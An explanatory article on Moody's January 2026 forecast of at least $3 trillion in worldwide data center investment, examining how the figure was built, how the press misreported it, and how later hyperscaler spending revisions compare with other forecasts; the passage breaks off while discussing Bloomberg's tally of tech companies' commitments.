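# Moody's estimate of $3 trillion in data center investment

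## What did Moody's say in January 2026?

On 12 January 2026, the credit rating agency Moody's Ratings forecast that data centers would draw at least $3 trillion of investment worldwide over the following five years. The forecast appeared in its 2026 global data center outlook, *Capacity growth remains robust as tenants prioritize speed to market*. A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses computer servers and the cooling and electrical equipment they need. The $3 trillion covers the servers, the buildings and new power plants to run them. Artificial intelligence (AI) accounts for much of the new demand, alongside cloud computing and ordinary internet services.

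The report belongs to an annual series, and four Moody's analysts presented it in a webinar, *2026 Data Centers Outlook*. DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, later ran the English text, which the Italian financial site BeBeez reposted in March as *2026 Outlook* (2026). Moody's, which assesses borrowers, took an interest in data center construction because it expected lenders to supply a large part of the money.

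### What a rating agency does, and who pays it

A credit rating is an agency's graded opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. On Moody's scale, Aaa is the highest grade and Baa3 is the lowest investment grade. Many insurers and pension funds can hold little debt rated below Baa3, so a company that falls below it has fewer potential lenders and usually pays more interest.

The six technology companies whose spending underlies the forecast had widely different credit ratings from Moody's Ratings in January 2026: Microsoft was rated Aaa, Alphabet Aa2, Meta Aa3, Amazon A1, Oracle Baa2 and CoreWeave Ba3. Oracle was one step above the lowest investment grade, with a negative outlook, meaning that a downgrade was more likely than an upgrade. CoreWeave was three steps below the lowest investment grade.

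Moody's defines credit risk as the chance that a borrower fails to pay on time and the loss to the lender if that happens. Its ratings don't cover the risk that a bond's market price falls, so an investor who has to sell a data center bond early can lose money even if the borrower never misses a payment.

A sector outlook sets out what the agency's analysts expect for a whole industry, here mostly over the next 12 to 18 months. It doesn't change any ratings. The readers are professionals. Moody's lists banks, investment managers, insurers, corporations and the public sector as its customers, and in its legal notice it warns retail investors against using its opinions to make investment decisions. A bank might read the outlook before deciding how many more data center loans to take on. The report ends with a list of two dozen earlier Moody's publications on data centers, on subjects including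 water management, electricity tariffs in Ohio and the tax revenue of US states, so the building boom evidently affects many borrowers besides technology companies.

Moody's discloses in the same legal notice that most issuers of the debt it rates agreed to pay for the rating before it was assigned. This gives an agency a reason to please borrowers, who can go to a competitor if they expect a harsh rating. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry into the 2008 crash, blamed the agencies for giving top ratings to risky mortgage bonds (Carrier Management, 2013).

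The same incentive exists in data centers, and it is growing. Moody's (2026) told investors on 18 February 2026 that it had rated a record $6.6 trillion of debt in 2025. In the fourth quarter, it rated more than $70 billion for companies including Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, partly in connection with their AI programs. Chief executive Rob Fauber named AI-driven data centers among the investments that this debt supported. Moody's therefore expected to collect fees from the heavy borrowing it was forecasting. It also rates several of the smaller companies that it used as examples in the outlook, such as Cipher Compute and WULF Compute.

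Several rules limit the conflict. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told regulators to stop relying on ratings and to supervise the agencies more closely. The act also requires each agency to maintain "an effective internal control structure" (quoted in A-Team Insight) over how it determines ratings. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, must examine the agencies every year and publish its essential findings. The newest report listed in the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* is from April 2026. These reports discuss conflicts of interest, according to the SEC (2025), and SEC staff must also summarize how the agencies responded to any material deficiencies. Moody's has its own independence policies and each year publishes information about certain ties between its directors and the companies it rates.

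These safeguards protect readers of ratings better than readers of forecasts, because the internal controls cover methods for grading debt and an outlook doesn't grade any. The outlook's text offers some reassurance. In it, Moody's raised the possibility of overbuilding in China, acknowledged growing questions about an "AI bubble", and conceded that its own cost assumptions might be too high, all of which would be unusual in a sales document. The conflict of interest would do more harm in ratings of individual deals, where a lenient opinion can directly lower a weak project's borrowing costs.

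### The parties to a data center

A large AI data center usually involves a chain of companies. An AI company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is at one end and needs enormous computing power to train and run its models. It typically gets that power through a hyperscaler, a company that runs very large data centers for its own services and for cloud customers. In January, Moody's counted six hyperscalers: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave. CoreWeave is also a neocloud, a newer cloud company that mainly rents out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models train and run.

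A hyperscaler can build a data center itself or become the tenant of a developer, a company that builds and owns the data center. The developer puts in some of its own money and borrows the rest. Its lenders may be banks, or investment funds and insurers that lend outside banks and public bond markets, which is known as private credit. The power supplier can be the local utility, an independent generating company or a plant on the site.

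Payments run the other way. The AI company pays the hyperscaler for computing, the hyperscaler pays rent to the developer, and the developer repays its lenders out of the rent. This is called project finance, in which lenders rely on one project's income and have limited or no claim on the owner's other assets. Because the safety of such a loan depends heavily on the tenant, lenders look for a pre-lease, a lease that the tenant signs before the building is finished.

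OpenAI has signed contracts for gigawatts of capacity, but according to BeBeez's text of the report, most of the financing behind those assets is based on long-term leases with a hyperscaler such as Microsoft or, increasingly, Oracle. If OpenAI ran short of money, Oracle would still owe its rent, but the lender is protected only as long as Oracle can pay. This is why Moody's described OpenAI's growing presence as a credit risk even in deals where OpenAI is not the tenant.

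Capital spending is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and power equipment. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital spending. When it turns negative, the company has to draw on its savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building.

### The five findings

Moody's Ratings organized the report around five findings:

1. Data center capacity will keep growing at a double-digit rate, and tenants will quickly earn money from what opens.
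2. Shortages of power, regulatory risk and local opposition continue to hold back construction.
3. Some tenants now accept construction risks that they used to leave to others, because they want their buildings sooner.
4. Institutional investors are lending more alongside banks, but a creditworthy company behind the lease is still essential.
5. GPUs cost so much that their users and owners will look for new ways to finance them.

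Moody's relied on the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, for the growth rate. The agency measures capacity by electricity consumption. Data centers used 436 terawatt-hours in 2024, and the agency estimated that this rose 20 percent to 525 in 2025 and projected a further 14 percent rise to about 600 in 2026. Consumption is an imperfect measure of capacity because a half-empty data center draws less power than a full one.

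Growth was uneven across regions. Developers in Europe planned to deliver a record 871 megawatts in 2025, less than the capacity of one of the one-gigawatt AI campuses that Moody's described elsewhere in the report. Latin America had 1.36 gigawatts installed and nearly 1 gigawatt more under construction, with vacancy below 5 percent in hubs such as São Paulo and Santiago. In the United States, most of the capacity due in 2026 was still near the largest existing markets, although remote parts of Texas and the Midwest were growing fast.

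The report's title comes from the third finding. Leases traditionally required power and other essential utilities to be available before a building counted as complete. Some tenants have dropped that condition, and some share the cost of unexpected events. This helps lenders because it moves part of the risk of delay from a developer with one project to a technology company with many. It also suggests that tenants badly want the space. Moody's observed that tenants were generally accepting late buildings instead of enforcing their rights under the lease, and it did not expect supply to catch up with demand for several years in most markets.

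Moody's acknowledged in its opening paragraph that the first and fourth findings are in tension. Hyperscalers have pre-leased most of the new capacity, which reduces the risk of empty buildings. But this also makes the same few companies responsible for a large share of the rent, so a change of plan at one of them would affect many lenders at once. Moody's calls this counterparty concentration risk.

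John Medina, a senior vice president at Moody's and one of the report's lead contacts, was cautious about the timing of demand. He told Bloomberg, in a story carried by Insurance Journal, that the capacity "will be needed at some point in the next 10 years or so", but that the pace of adoption was hard to predict. This is a weaker claim than the $3 trillion figure suggests, and it offers little reassurance to a lender whose loan falls due in five years if the demand takes nine to arrive.

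### What the press made of it

Moody's wrote "over the next five years", and its forecast chart has a bar for each year from 2026 to 2030. News outlets disagreed about the period. Bloomberg's story correctly said five years, and FinAi News ran it as *Data centers will need $3 trillion through 2030, Moody's says* (2026), with the correct end date. The Independent's *AI's insatiable thirst for data centers will need $3 trillion in investment* said four years, and Construction Owners put the end at 2031. Construction Dive corrected its timeline to end in 2030. The mistakes probably come from subtracting 2026 from 2030 to get four years, or adding five to 2026 to get 2031. The length of the period changes the average annual investment, since $3 trillion is $600 billion a year over five years but $750 billion a year over four.

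In July 2026, Moody's head of sustainable finance assessments, Swami Venkataraman, again put the need at $3 trillion "over the next five years" in *Sustainable debt finds a niche in data centers* (2026). Taken literally, that moves the end of the period to the middle of 2031, but the amount had not changed, so this looks like the January forecast restated.

Some outlets also misreported a second number. Moody's expected the six hyperscalers to invest $500 billion in 2026, after nearly $400 billion in 2025. It has since raised the 2026 figure more than once (Moody's Ratings put it at $785 billion in one later update). FinAi News gave the $500 billion as the figure for 2025 in its subheading. Several outlets, including Insurance Journal and The Independent, called it data center investment. In the report, it is the companies' capital investment, which is broader and for Amazon also includes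 warehouses.

The most consequential confusion is about who will pay. The Independent reported both that most of the money would come from big technology companies and that much of it would have to come from creditors. The English text of Moody's report gives no percentage for either. Moody's wrote that banks would play a "prominent role" in financing data centers under construction and that institutional investors would increasingly lend alongside them. It listed project finance, corporate bank loans, private capital, and equity from developers and tenants as sources of the money raised so far to develop data centers, but didn't say how much each had contributed. Venkataraman's July article has a similar list, which begins with the technology companies' retained earnings, and it doesn't give amounts or percentages for each source either.

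The two statements in The Independent can both be true because the categories overlap. When Meta sells bonds and buys servers with the proceeds, the money comes from both a technology company and its creditors.

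## How was the $3 trillion calculated?

Moody's Ratings' forecast chart splits the $3 trillion by year and divides each year's investment among servers and other computing equipment, data center buildings with their mechanical and electrical systems, and new power capacity. The chart's title describes the total as the investment needed to keep pace with projected growth in data center capacity, so the analysts seem to have started from a projection of how much capacity the world will add and then estimated its cost. They didn't publish the formula or a cost per megawatt, so outsiders can check the result only roughly.

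### The three parts of the total

Servers use around 60 percent of the electricity in a modern data center, while storage and networking equipment use up to about 5 percent each, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Energy demand from AI*. In AI data centers, the most expensive servers contain GPUs, which Moody's called the largest single capital expense. In the text on BeBeez, Moody's adds that the computing equipment can cost several times as much as the building, because tenants doing the most advanced work typically replace their servers every four years. Servers are therefore probably the largest of the three parts, although Moody's gives no percentages.

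The second part is the building and the equipment that keeps the servers running. The mechanical equipment is mainly for cooling. The electrical equipment includes batteries and backup generators for power cuts.

A utility or an independent generating company may pay for the third part, the new power plants, so technology companies and data center developers may not spend all of the $3 trillion themselves.

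The chart's vertical axis runs to $800 billion, but Moody's doesn't give yearly values. Briefly's *$3T AI infrastructure boom rolls on amid profit doubts*, which summarizes a story in The Register, says investment will peak in 2029 and decline in 2030. That may be an accurate reading of the bars, but it is third-hand and gives no amounts.

### The assumptions about power

The chart's notes in the Portuguese translation of the Moody's Ratings report list three assumptions, all about electricity. Moody's used US construction costs for power generation. It left out the cost of transmission, the high-voltage lines that carry power from the plant to the customer. It also assumed that new combined-cycle gas turbines would meet 50 percent of the added power needs. Combined-cycle plants burn gas in one turbine and use the waste heat to make steam for a second, which produces more electricity from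 the same fuel.

The total excludes transmission, so it understates the full cost of supplying power to the new data centers. The effect of the gas assumption is harder to judge because Moody's doesn't identify the source of the other 50 percent. Using existing plants with spare capacity would require little new investment, while building new wind, solar or nuclear plants would require a lot.

Moody's also assumes a larger role for gas than the IEA does. In *Energy supply for AI*, the IEA expects renewables to meet nearly half of the additional demand worldwide over five years, followed by natural gas and coal. Moody's mix looks more like a forecast for the United States, where Moody's expects developers to build many gas plants near the gas fields of Texas, Pennsylvania and Ohio.

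Moody's says data centers that generate their own power often install more capacity than they need, so they can keep running while a turbine is out of service. It doesn't say whether the $3 trillion allows for these spare turbines.

### The inputs

Moody's supports the forecast with two sets of figures. One is capital spending by the six hyperscalers, which it expected to rise from nearly $400 billion in 2025 to $600 billion in 2027. The five largest, without CoreWeave, spent $211 billion in 2024, 66 percent more than the year before, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Moody's AI Spending Surge Will Keep Driving Hyperscaler Race*. Spending nearly doubled in 2025, partly because the count now included CoreWeave, but Moody's expected growth to slow to 25 percent in 2026 and 20 percent in 2027.

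Moody's wrote that this spending supports the forecast but didn't explain how it enters the calculation. Adding it up wouldn't produce the $3 trillion total, because the figures stop in 2027, leave out all other companies and include some assets unrelated to data centers. The 2024 figure also excluded finance leases, which are long leases that accounting rules treat much like purchases.

The other set is the IEA's electricity series, which rises to about 600 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2026. Moody's charted it to 2030 under the IEA's central scenario, called the base case. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which the IEA published later, puts 2025 consumption lower, at 485 TWh, and projects 950 TWh in 2030.

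| Data center electricity use (TWh) | 2024 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures quoted by Moody's | 436 | 525 | not printed |
| IEA base case of 2025 | 415 | not given | 945 |
| IEA's later update | about 415 (implied) | 485 | 950 |

The implied 2024 figure comes from the 17 percent growth that the IEA reported for 2025 in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Moody's had used 20 percent. Its 2025 input was about 40 TWh, or 8 percent, above the IEA's later count. Roughly half of that gap already existed in 2024, which suggests that the two series partly measure different things.

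The IEA's update lowered the starting point but barely changed the figure for 2030, so consumption now has to grow by 465 TWh within Moody's five years instead of 420. If investment rises in line with added consumption, the revision raises the required investment by about 11 percent rather than lowering it. The world also has to build faster, since consumption must now grow by about 14 percent a year instead of 12 or 13.

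The two inputs are not fully independent, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The main input to the IEA's electricity model is the industry's own near-term projection of server shipments, and the hyperscalers are among the largest buyers of servers. If the hyperscalers have overestimated their needs, both the spending and electricity figures will be too high.

### A price for projected growth

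The $3 trillion is the estimated cost of the projected capacity, not a sum of signed contracts, approved budgets or announced projects. Some of the money is already committed, because hyperscalers have pre-leased most of the capacity now under construction, but much of the spending for 2029 and 2030 will depend on decisions companies haven't made yet.

News coverage blurred the distinction between the investment data centers need and the investment they will receive. The headline of Bloomberg's story on FinAi News is about what data centers "will need", but the first sentence describes $3 trillion as "set to flow" into them. The two amounts are the same only if investors supply everything the projection requires.

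In the IEA's Headwinds scenario, companies adopt AI more slowly than expected, local bottlenecks delay construction, and data centers' electricity use levels off after 2030 at around 700 TWh. Growth from 2025 to 2030 would be less than half of what the agency now projects. The world would need far fewer new buildings and power plants, but investment wouldn't necessarily fall by half, since companies would still replace old servers.

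Calculating a financing need from projected capacity is also somewhat circular. The IEA warns that data center growth is sensitive to financing conditions and investors' expected returns. If lenders became more cautious, developers would build less and the amount "needed" would fall too, so a shortage of money might never show up as a gap between the financing needed and the financing available.

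### Two checks (the author's own arithmetic)

Moody's published neither of the following calculations. Both use round published figures, and they test only whether the total is plausible.

Moody's assumed that the six hyperscalers would invest $500 billion in 2026 and $600 billion in 2027, or $1.1 trillion together. That leaves $1.9 trillion of the $3 trillion for 2028 to 2030, about $633 billion a year. The six companies could almost reach the total by themselves if they held their spending at the 2027 level.

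This calculation makes the remainder too small by counting all of the six companies' capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses. It also assumes that nobody else spends anything in 2026 and 2027, which has the opposite effect. If Chinese technology companies, independent developers and power producers together invested $200 billion a year in those two years, only $1.5 trillion would remain, or $500 billion a year, which is less than the six companies alone were due to spend in 2027.

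The forecast also looks modest compared with recent investment. Global investment in data centers reached half a trillion dollars in 2024, according to NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA*. Moody's total averages $600 billion a year, only 20 percent more, even though it includes power plants. Moody's has since raised its spending figure for 2026, which leaves less of the $3 trillion for the later years.

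The second check divides the total by the amount of electricity demand that it would serve. On the IEA's updated figures, data centers will use 465 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025. A year has 8,760 hours, so the average load, meaning consumption spread evenly over the year, rises by about 53 gigawatts:

465 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 53 GW

$3 trillion ÷ 53 GW ≈ $57 billion per gigawatt

With Moody's starting point of 525 TWh and the IEA's earlier projection of 945 TWh for 2030, the added load is 48 gigawatts and the cost is about $63 billion per gigawatt. Neither result is the price of a one-gigawatt data center.

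Developers build data centers for the highest load they may have to serve, which is well above the average load. In its *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026), the property company JLL projects that the sector will add 97 gigawatts of capacity between 2026 and 2030 and could reach 200 gigawatts in total. Together, JLL's and the IEA's figures imply that data centers use a little over half of their capacity on average, although the two organizations may define data centers differently. Dividing $3 trillion by the 97 gigawatts of added capacity gives only about $31 billion per gigawatt.

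Server replacement distorts the ratio in the other direction. A company that buys servers in 2026 and replaces them in 2030 pays twice within the forecast period but may add load only once. Moody's doesn't say how much of the total is for replacements. If that share is large, new capacity costs less than either ratio implies.

The IEA estimates that a data center takes two to three years to bring into operation, so part of the money spent in 2030 will pay for capacity that opens later. The mix of equipment also changes, because the IEA expects electricity use by specialized AI servers to grow by 30 percent a year, compared with 9 percent for conventional servers. The same load costs more to equip with GPUs than with ordinary processors.

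Even so, the total is at least the right order of magnitude. The consultancy McKinsey estimated $5.2 trillion for 125 gigawatts of new AI capacity, or about $42 billion per gigawatt. JLL's 97 gigawatts include conventional data centers, which would lower the average cost per gigawatt.

### Is $3 trillion a minimum?

Moody's forecast investment of "at least" $3 trillion, but warned in the next sentence that its US cost assumptions "may prove to be excessively high" because half of the growth in demand is in the Asia-Pacific region, where construction is cheaper. The total could therefore be less than $3 trillion, even though Moody's presented that figure as a minimum.

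The statements are compatible if "at least" reflects the chance that companies build more than projected and the warning concerns the price of each unit they build, but Moody's doesn't explain either. It's also unclear how widely Moody's applied US costs, since the chart's notes mention them only for power generation, while the warning refers to construction costs in general. Servers trade internationally, so cheap labor and land in Asia would mainly reduce the cost of buildings and power plants. If servers make up most of the total, the possible overestimate is limited.

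Moody's separate estimate for Asia-Pacific gives some idea of the possible size. Moody's expected growth in the region to require up to $900 billion by 2030, and GMT8 Press (2025) had reported a range of $800 billion to $900 billion from a Moody's study in July 2025. The higher figure is 30 percent of $3 trillion, but the region has half of the growth, so its proportional share would be $1.5 trillion. Replacing that share with $900 billion would reduce the worldwide total to $2.4 trillion, well below the supposed minimum.

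However, this substitution probably exaggerates the problem. The regional estimate covers only hyperscale sites, co-location sites (where several customers rent space) and small "edge" sites close to users, which together make up 60 to 65 percent of the region's capacity. The rest is in enterprise data centers, which companies run for themselves. Moody's also doesn't say whether the $900 billion includes power plants.

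Moody's expected the 16 gigawatts of Asian capacity covered by the estimate to grow by about 20 percent a year, which would add roughly 24 gigawatts in five years. At $900 billion for the region, that is about $38 billion per gigawatt, more than the $31 billion you get by dividing the worldwide total by JLL's 97 gigawatts. The regional figures therefore don't show that capacity in Asia is cheap, either.

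Asia-Pacific's share of growth may also be a little below half. In the IEA's 2025 base case, worldwide consumption rises by 530 TWh between 2024 and 2030. The United States accounts for about 240 TWh of that, China for 175, Europe for more than 45 and Japan for 15, which leaves about 55 TWh for all other countries. Even if all of that were in Asia-Pacific, the region's share would be about 46 percent.

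On the whole, the evidence favors reading the estimate as "at least $3 trillion". Moody's left out transmission, and it expected shortages of skilled labor, copper and electrical equipment to keep pushing up construction costs in 2026. Its spending figures for the six hyperscalers also make a lower total unlikely.

Moody's expected China, the largest market in Asia-Pacific, to grow mostly through domestic technology companies, developers and operators, so Western lenders may finance little of that growth. Moody's gave no dollar estimate for other regions. In Europe's five largest markets (Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin), it expected about 500 megawatts of new capacity in each of 2026 and 2027. Five years at that pace would add 2.5 gigawatts, about a tenth of the growth it projected for Asia-Pacific.

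### Moody's earlier estimates

Moody's had published similar totals before. An infographic by Mansi, Penkar and colleagues, *Data centers will require more than $2 trillion*, put the need at about $2 trillion over five years, through 2028. In January 2025, the trade publication W.Media reported a Moody's estimate of around $2.5 trillion through 2028. Later that year, Moody's Ratings promoted a podcast by saying that investment "could top $2 trillion in the next four years". The podcast estimate is the closest predecessor of the $3 trillion estimate.

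| Moody's estimate | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infographic | about $2 trillion | five years, through 2028 | $400 billion |
| Outlook, January 2025 | about $2.5 trillion | through 2028 | $625 billion, if counted from 2025 |
| Podcast, 2025 | more than $2 trillion | four years | more than $500 billion |
| Outlook, January 2026 | at least $3 trillion | five years, through 2030 | at least $600 billion |

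The total rose by half between the podcast and the 2026 outlook, but the annual average rose by only a fifth because the newer forecast covers an extra year. The new average is slightly lower than the one in the January 2025 outlook, but that outlook estimated the investment needed to meet "unconstrained" growth in demand, which assumes that shortages of power, equipment and labor don't hold back construction.

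## Has $3 trillion proved too low?

The $3 trillion estimate will almost certainly hold as a minimum, but it is now far too low as a guide to what data centers will cost by 2030. On 30 November 2026, Moody's Ratings put capital spending by the same six hyperscalers at $800 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027, according to 观点网's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026). In January, Moody's had expected $500 billion for 2026 and $600 billion for 2027.

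At the new rates, the six companies will spend at least $1.8 trillion in 2026 and 2027, or 60 percent of the five-year total. That leaves at most $1.2 trillion for 2028 to 2030, or $400 billion a year, half of what they are spending in 2026. The January figures left about $633 billion a year.

The axis of Moody's January chart stops at $800 billion, so the analysts presumably expected annual investment worldwide, including new power plants, not to exceed that amount in any year. But six companies are reaching it by themselves in the first year.

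### How the forecast changed

Most of the increase came within weeks of the January report, when the companies announced their spending plans for the year. *Hyperscaler Capex 2026*, by the credit research firm CreditSights, lists the early forecasts that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta gave for their own spending in 2026. These total $490 billion to $520 billion, about as much as Moody's had just forecast for all six companies. CreditSights describes the plans as far above analysts' consensus estimates.

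The companies raised their guidance again during the year, but by much less. In October, Fortune gave newer figures in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026).

| Company | Guidance for 2026, early in the year | Guidance for 2026, October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | not listed by CreditSights | about $170 billion |
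| Meta | $115–135 billion | up to $145 billion |

The October figures total as much as $740 billion, which leaves about $60 billion of Moody's $800 billion for Oracle and CoreWeave. At the end of July, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) had reported that big technology companies were expected to spend $745 billion in 2026, so plans for the year seem to have settled by the summer.

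In May, Moody's Ratings also raised its March forecast to $785 billion for 2026 and nearly $1 trillion for 2027, which it called "significantly higher" than the earlier figures. The November forecast barely changed those numbers.

Moody's mistake was mainly in its forecast for 2026. In January, it expected spending to grow by 25 percent that year, but spending is doubling. For 2027, it expected 20 percent growth, and the November figures imply 25 percent or somewhat more, from a much higher base.

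The two forecasts may not count Amazon in the same way. Moody's Ratings' *2026 AI Outlook* (2025), a set of slides dated 10 December 2025, counted only the spending of Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, which Moody's had to estimate. If the January outlook did the same, its figures left out Amazon's warehouses, and part of the later increase comes only from a change of definition.

A narrower definition probably explains only a little of the $300 billion that Moody's has added to its forecast for 2026. Moody's January figure for 2025, nearly $400 billion, is close to the $416 billion in *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart from the asset manager Vanguard. The comparison supports this only if Vanguard's count includes all of Amazon's spending.

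### Comparing six companies with the whole world

Like the earlier check on the January figures, this comparison counts the six companies' offices and warehouses but leaves out what everyone else spends.

Moody's expected the leading Chinese companies to spend about $140 billion in 2026 and $165 billion in 2027, up from $65 billion in 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. Including them raises the total for 2026 and 2027 to $2.1 trillion. That would leave less than $300 billion of the $3 trillion for the whole world to spend in each remaining year of the decade.

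For spending to follow the path forecast in January, the deduction for warehouses and offices would have to be implausibly large. If 2028 to 2030 are to match the forecast's average of $600 billion a year, the first two years can account for only $1.2 trillion of the $3 trillion total. That would require a third of the six companies' spending in those two years to go to something other than data centers, and everyone else to spend nothing on data centers.

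The market research firm Dell'Oro avoids most of this problem because it estimates data center spending directly and worldwide. In June 2026, it raised its forecast for the year to more than $1 trillion, as IEEE ComSoc's *Dell'Oro* (2026) reported. That is more than a third of Moody's five-year total, even though it presumably excludes power plants.

### More data centers, or more expensive ones?

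If prices have risen, spending 60 percent more than planned buys less than 60 percent more computing capacity. Moody's hasn't said how much of its increase comes from higher prices and how much from added capacity. If the same data center costs 20 percent more to build and equip, 60 percent more spending buys 33 percent more capacity. If it costs 40 percent more, the extra capacity is only 14 percent.

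Memory chips, which hold the data that GPUs work on, have clearly become more expensive. Dell'Oro found that nearly all server makers benefited from higher prices in the first quarter of 2026, and it traced those prices to memory. It also suspected that some customers had bought early to avoid further increases. Early buying raises the 2026 figures but not the five-year total, because those customers will buy less in a later year.

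The shortage will take time to end. The consulting firm Deloitte says the three largest memory makers may increase their combined capital spending by nearly 340 percent between 2024 and 2027. But it doesn't expect this to lower prices much in the next year or two, because a new memory plant often takes three to five years to build and reach full production.

The hyperscalers are partly responsible for the prices they pay. Deloitte attributes the surge in memory sales to their investment, and Moody's said in the title of its May update that their spending was fueling the memory shortage. When several companies with very large budgets compete for a fixed supply of chips, part of each budget increase goes toward paying chipmakers higher prices.

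There is also evidence of real growth. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, expects revenue from AI servers to approach $920 billion in 2027. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) attributes the increase to growing shipments and costlier components, which raise the average price of a rack, but doesn't divide the increase between the two.

The IEA's later update raised the expected growth in electricity consumption by only about 11 percent, while forecasts of spending have risen far more. Since a server doesn't use more power when its price rises, this gap is rough evidence of higher prices, although the IEA's projection may have lagged behind the companies' plans.

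Buildings also cost more, as Moody's had expected in January. In November, it said chip shortages and limited power would make data centers slower and more expensive to build in 2027.

The higher spending reflects both volume and price, and the published figures don't allow a reliable split. The distinction matters to lenders because a data center with more expensive memory doesn't have more computing to sell. If part of the extra $300 billion is inflation, debt is growing faster than the capacity that generates the revenue to repay it.

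### Other forecasts

Moody's is now among the more cautious forecasters for 2027. Its competitor S&P Global Ratings expects six companies to invest more than $1.3 trillion that year (*AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027*, 2026). S&P's six include SpaceX in place of CoreWeave. TrendForce counts nine companies: Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Vanguard's chart shows the typical forecast among financial analysts.

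| Forecast of capital spending | Companies covered | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's Ratings, January | six US companies | $500 billion | $600 billion |
| Moody's Ratings, May | the same six | $785 billion | nearly $1 trillion |
| Moody's in November, from 观点网 | the same six | $800 billion | over $1 trillion |
| Vanguard | hyperscalers | $777 billion | about $1.1 trillion |
| S&P Global Ratings, August | six, with SpaceX | not given | over $1.3 trillion |
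| TrendForce in October, from EconoTimes | five US and four Chinese | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion |

TrendForce's figure for 2026 is higher than Moody's almost entirely because it includes Chinese companies. Subtracting Moody's $140 billion for the leading Chinese companies from TrendForce's $957 billion leaves $817 billion for the American ones, 2 percent more than Moody's $800 billion. This comparison is approximate because the two firms may not count exactly the same Chinese companies and TrendForce leaves out CoreWeave.

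The same adjustment doesn't reconcile the estimates for 2027. Taking $165 billion off TrendForce's $1.5 trillion leaves more than $1.3 trillion, which matches S&P's figure but is about $335 billion above the $1 trillion that Moody's treats as a minimum. Scope therefore explains about a third of the gap between TrendForce's figure and Moody's. The rest is a disagreement about how fast spending will grow, unless Moody's expects much more than its minimum.

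Deloitte is the outlier for 2026, expecting hyperscalers to spend over $1 trillion, more than double what they had planned in January. That implies a January figure about the same as Moody's, but Deloitte's 2026 forecast is well above the sum of the companies' own guidance, so it may be counting more companies.

The longer-term totals vary more. JLL, the property company, published its estimate in the same month as Moody's, but gave $3 trillion as a maximum ("up to") where Moody's gave it as a minimum ("at least"). S&P's total comes from an outlook dated 3 September, reported in EconoTimes' *S&P Has Not Estimated Additional Hyperscaler AI Debt Exposure* (2026).

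| Estimate | Date | Period | Scope | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | 2025 | through 2030 | worldwide, AI capacity only | $5.2 trillion |
| Moody's Ratings | January 2026 | 2026–2030 | worldwide; servers, buildings and power plants | at least $3 trillion |
| JLL | January 2026 | 2026–2030 | worldwide; property and computing equipment | up to $3 trillion |
| S&P, from EconoTimes | September 2026 | 2025–2030 | six US companies' AI and data center investment | over $7 trillion |
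| Vanguard, yearly figures added up | undated | 2026–2030 | hyperscalers' capital spending | about $5.4 trillion |

JLL expects new data centers to create $1.2 trillion of property value, and tenants to spend another $1 trillion to $2 trillion on computing equipment. Its total matches Moody's partly by coincidence, because the $1.2 trillion is the value of finished buildings rather than the cost of constructing them, and JLL doesn't list power plants.

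JLL also expected hyperscalers to spend about $1 trillion on data centers between 2024 and 2026. Vanguard's figures for those years add up to $1.43 trillion. Even allowing for spending outside data centers, JLL, like Moody's in January, probably underestimated 2026.

S&P's $7 trillion covers six years, one more than Moody's total. Removing about $400 billion for 2025 leaves roughly $6.6 trillion for the same five years, still more than double Moody's figure. The gap is harder to explain because S&P counts only six companies, while Moody's counts investment worldwide, including new power plants. S&P's inclusion of SpaceX could explain some of the gap, but SpaceX would have to spend trillions to account for all of it.

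The date of the forecast explains more of the difference. Earlier in 2026, S&P expected the five largest cloud companies to spend about $750 billion that year and to reach $1 trillion only by 2029, according to The DESK's *Ratings & Analysis*. By August, it expected $1.3 trillion in 2027. SpaceX accounts for some of that change, but S&P also seems to expect the rest of the spending at least two years sooner than it did before.

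McKinsey's 2025 estimate is the exception, because it is older than Moody's and much higher. Events in 2026 have made it look more realistic than either January total, although McKinsey couldn't have known how much memory prices would rise.

Forecasters disagree most about the years after 2027. If S&P's six companies spend about $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, S&P's total leaves $4.5 trillion for 2028 to 2030, an average of $1.5 trillion a year. The consensus in Vanguard's chart stays at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030.

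### Bloomberg's $3 trillion of commitments

A different $3 trillion figure appeared in October 2026. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bloomberg had added up the future spending disclosed in the financial reports of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, and that the total was more than $3 trillion. This total measures something different from Moody's estimate, so it doesn't mean that the five companies have already signed contracts for all the investment Moody's predicted.

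Bloomberg's total consists of $1.3 trillion for future leases and $1.9 trillion for other orders. Many of the orders are purchase commitments. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) defines a purchase commitment as a signed promise to pay for equipment that the seller hasn't delivered yet. The commitment stays off the buyer's balance sheet until delivery.

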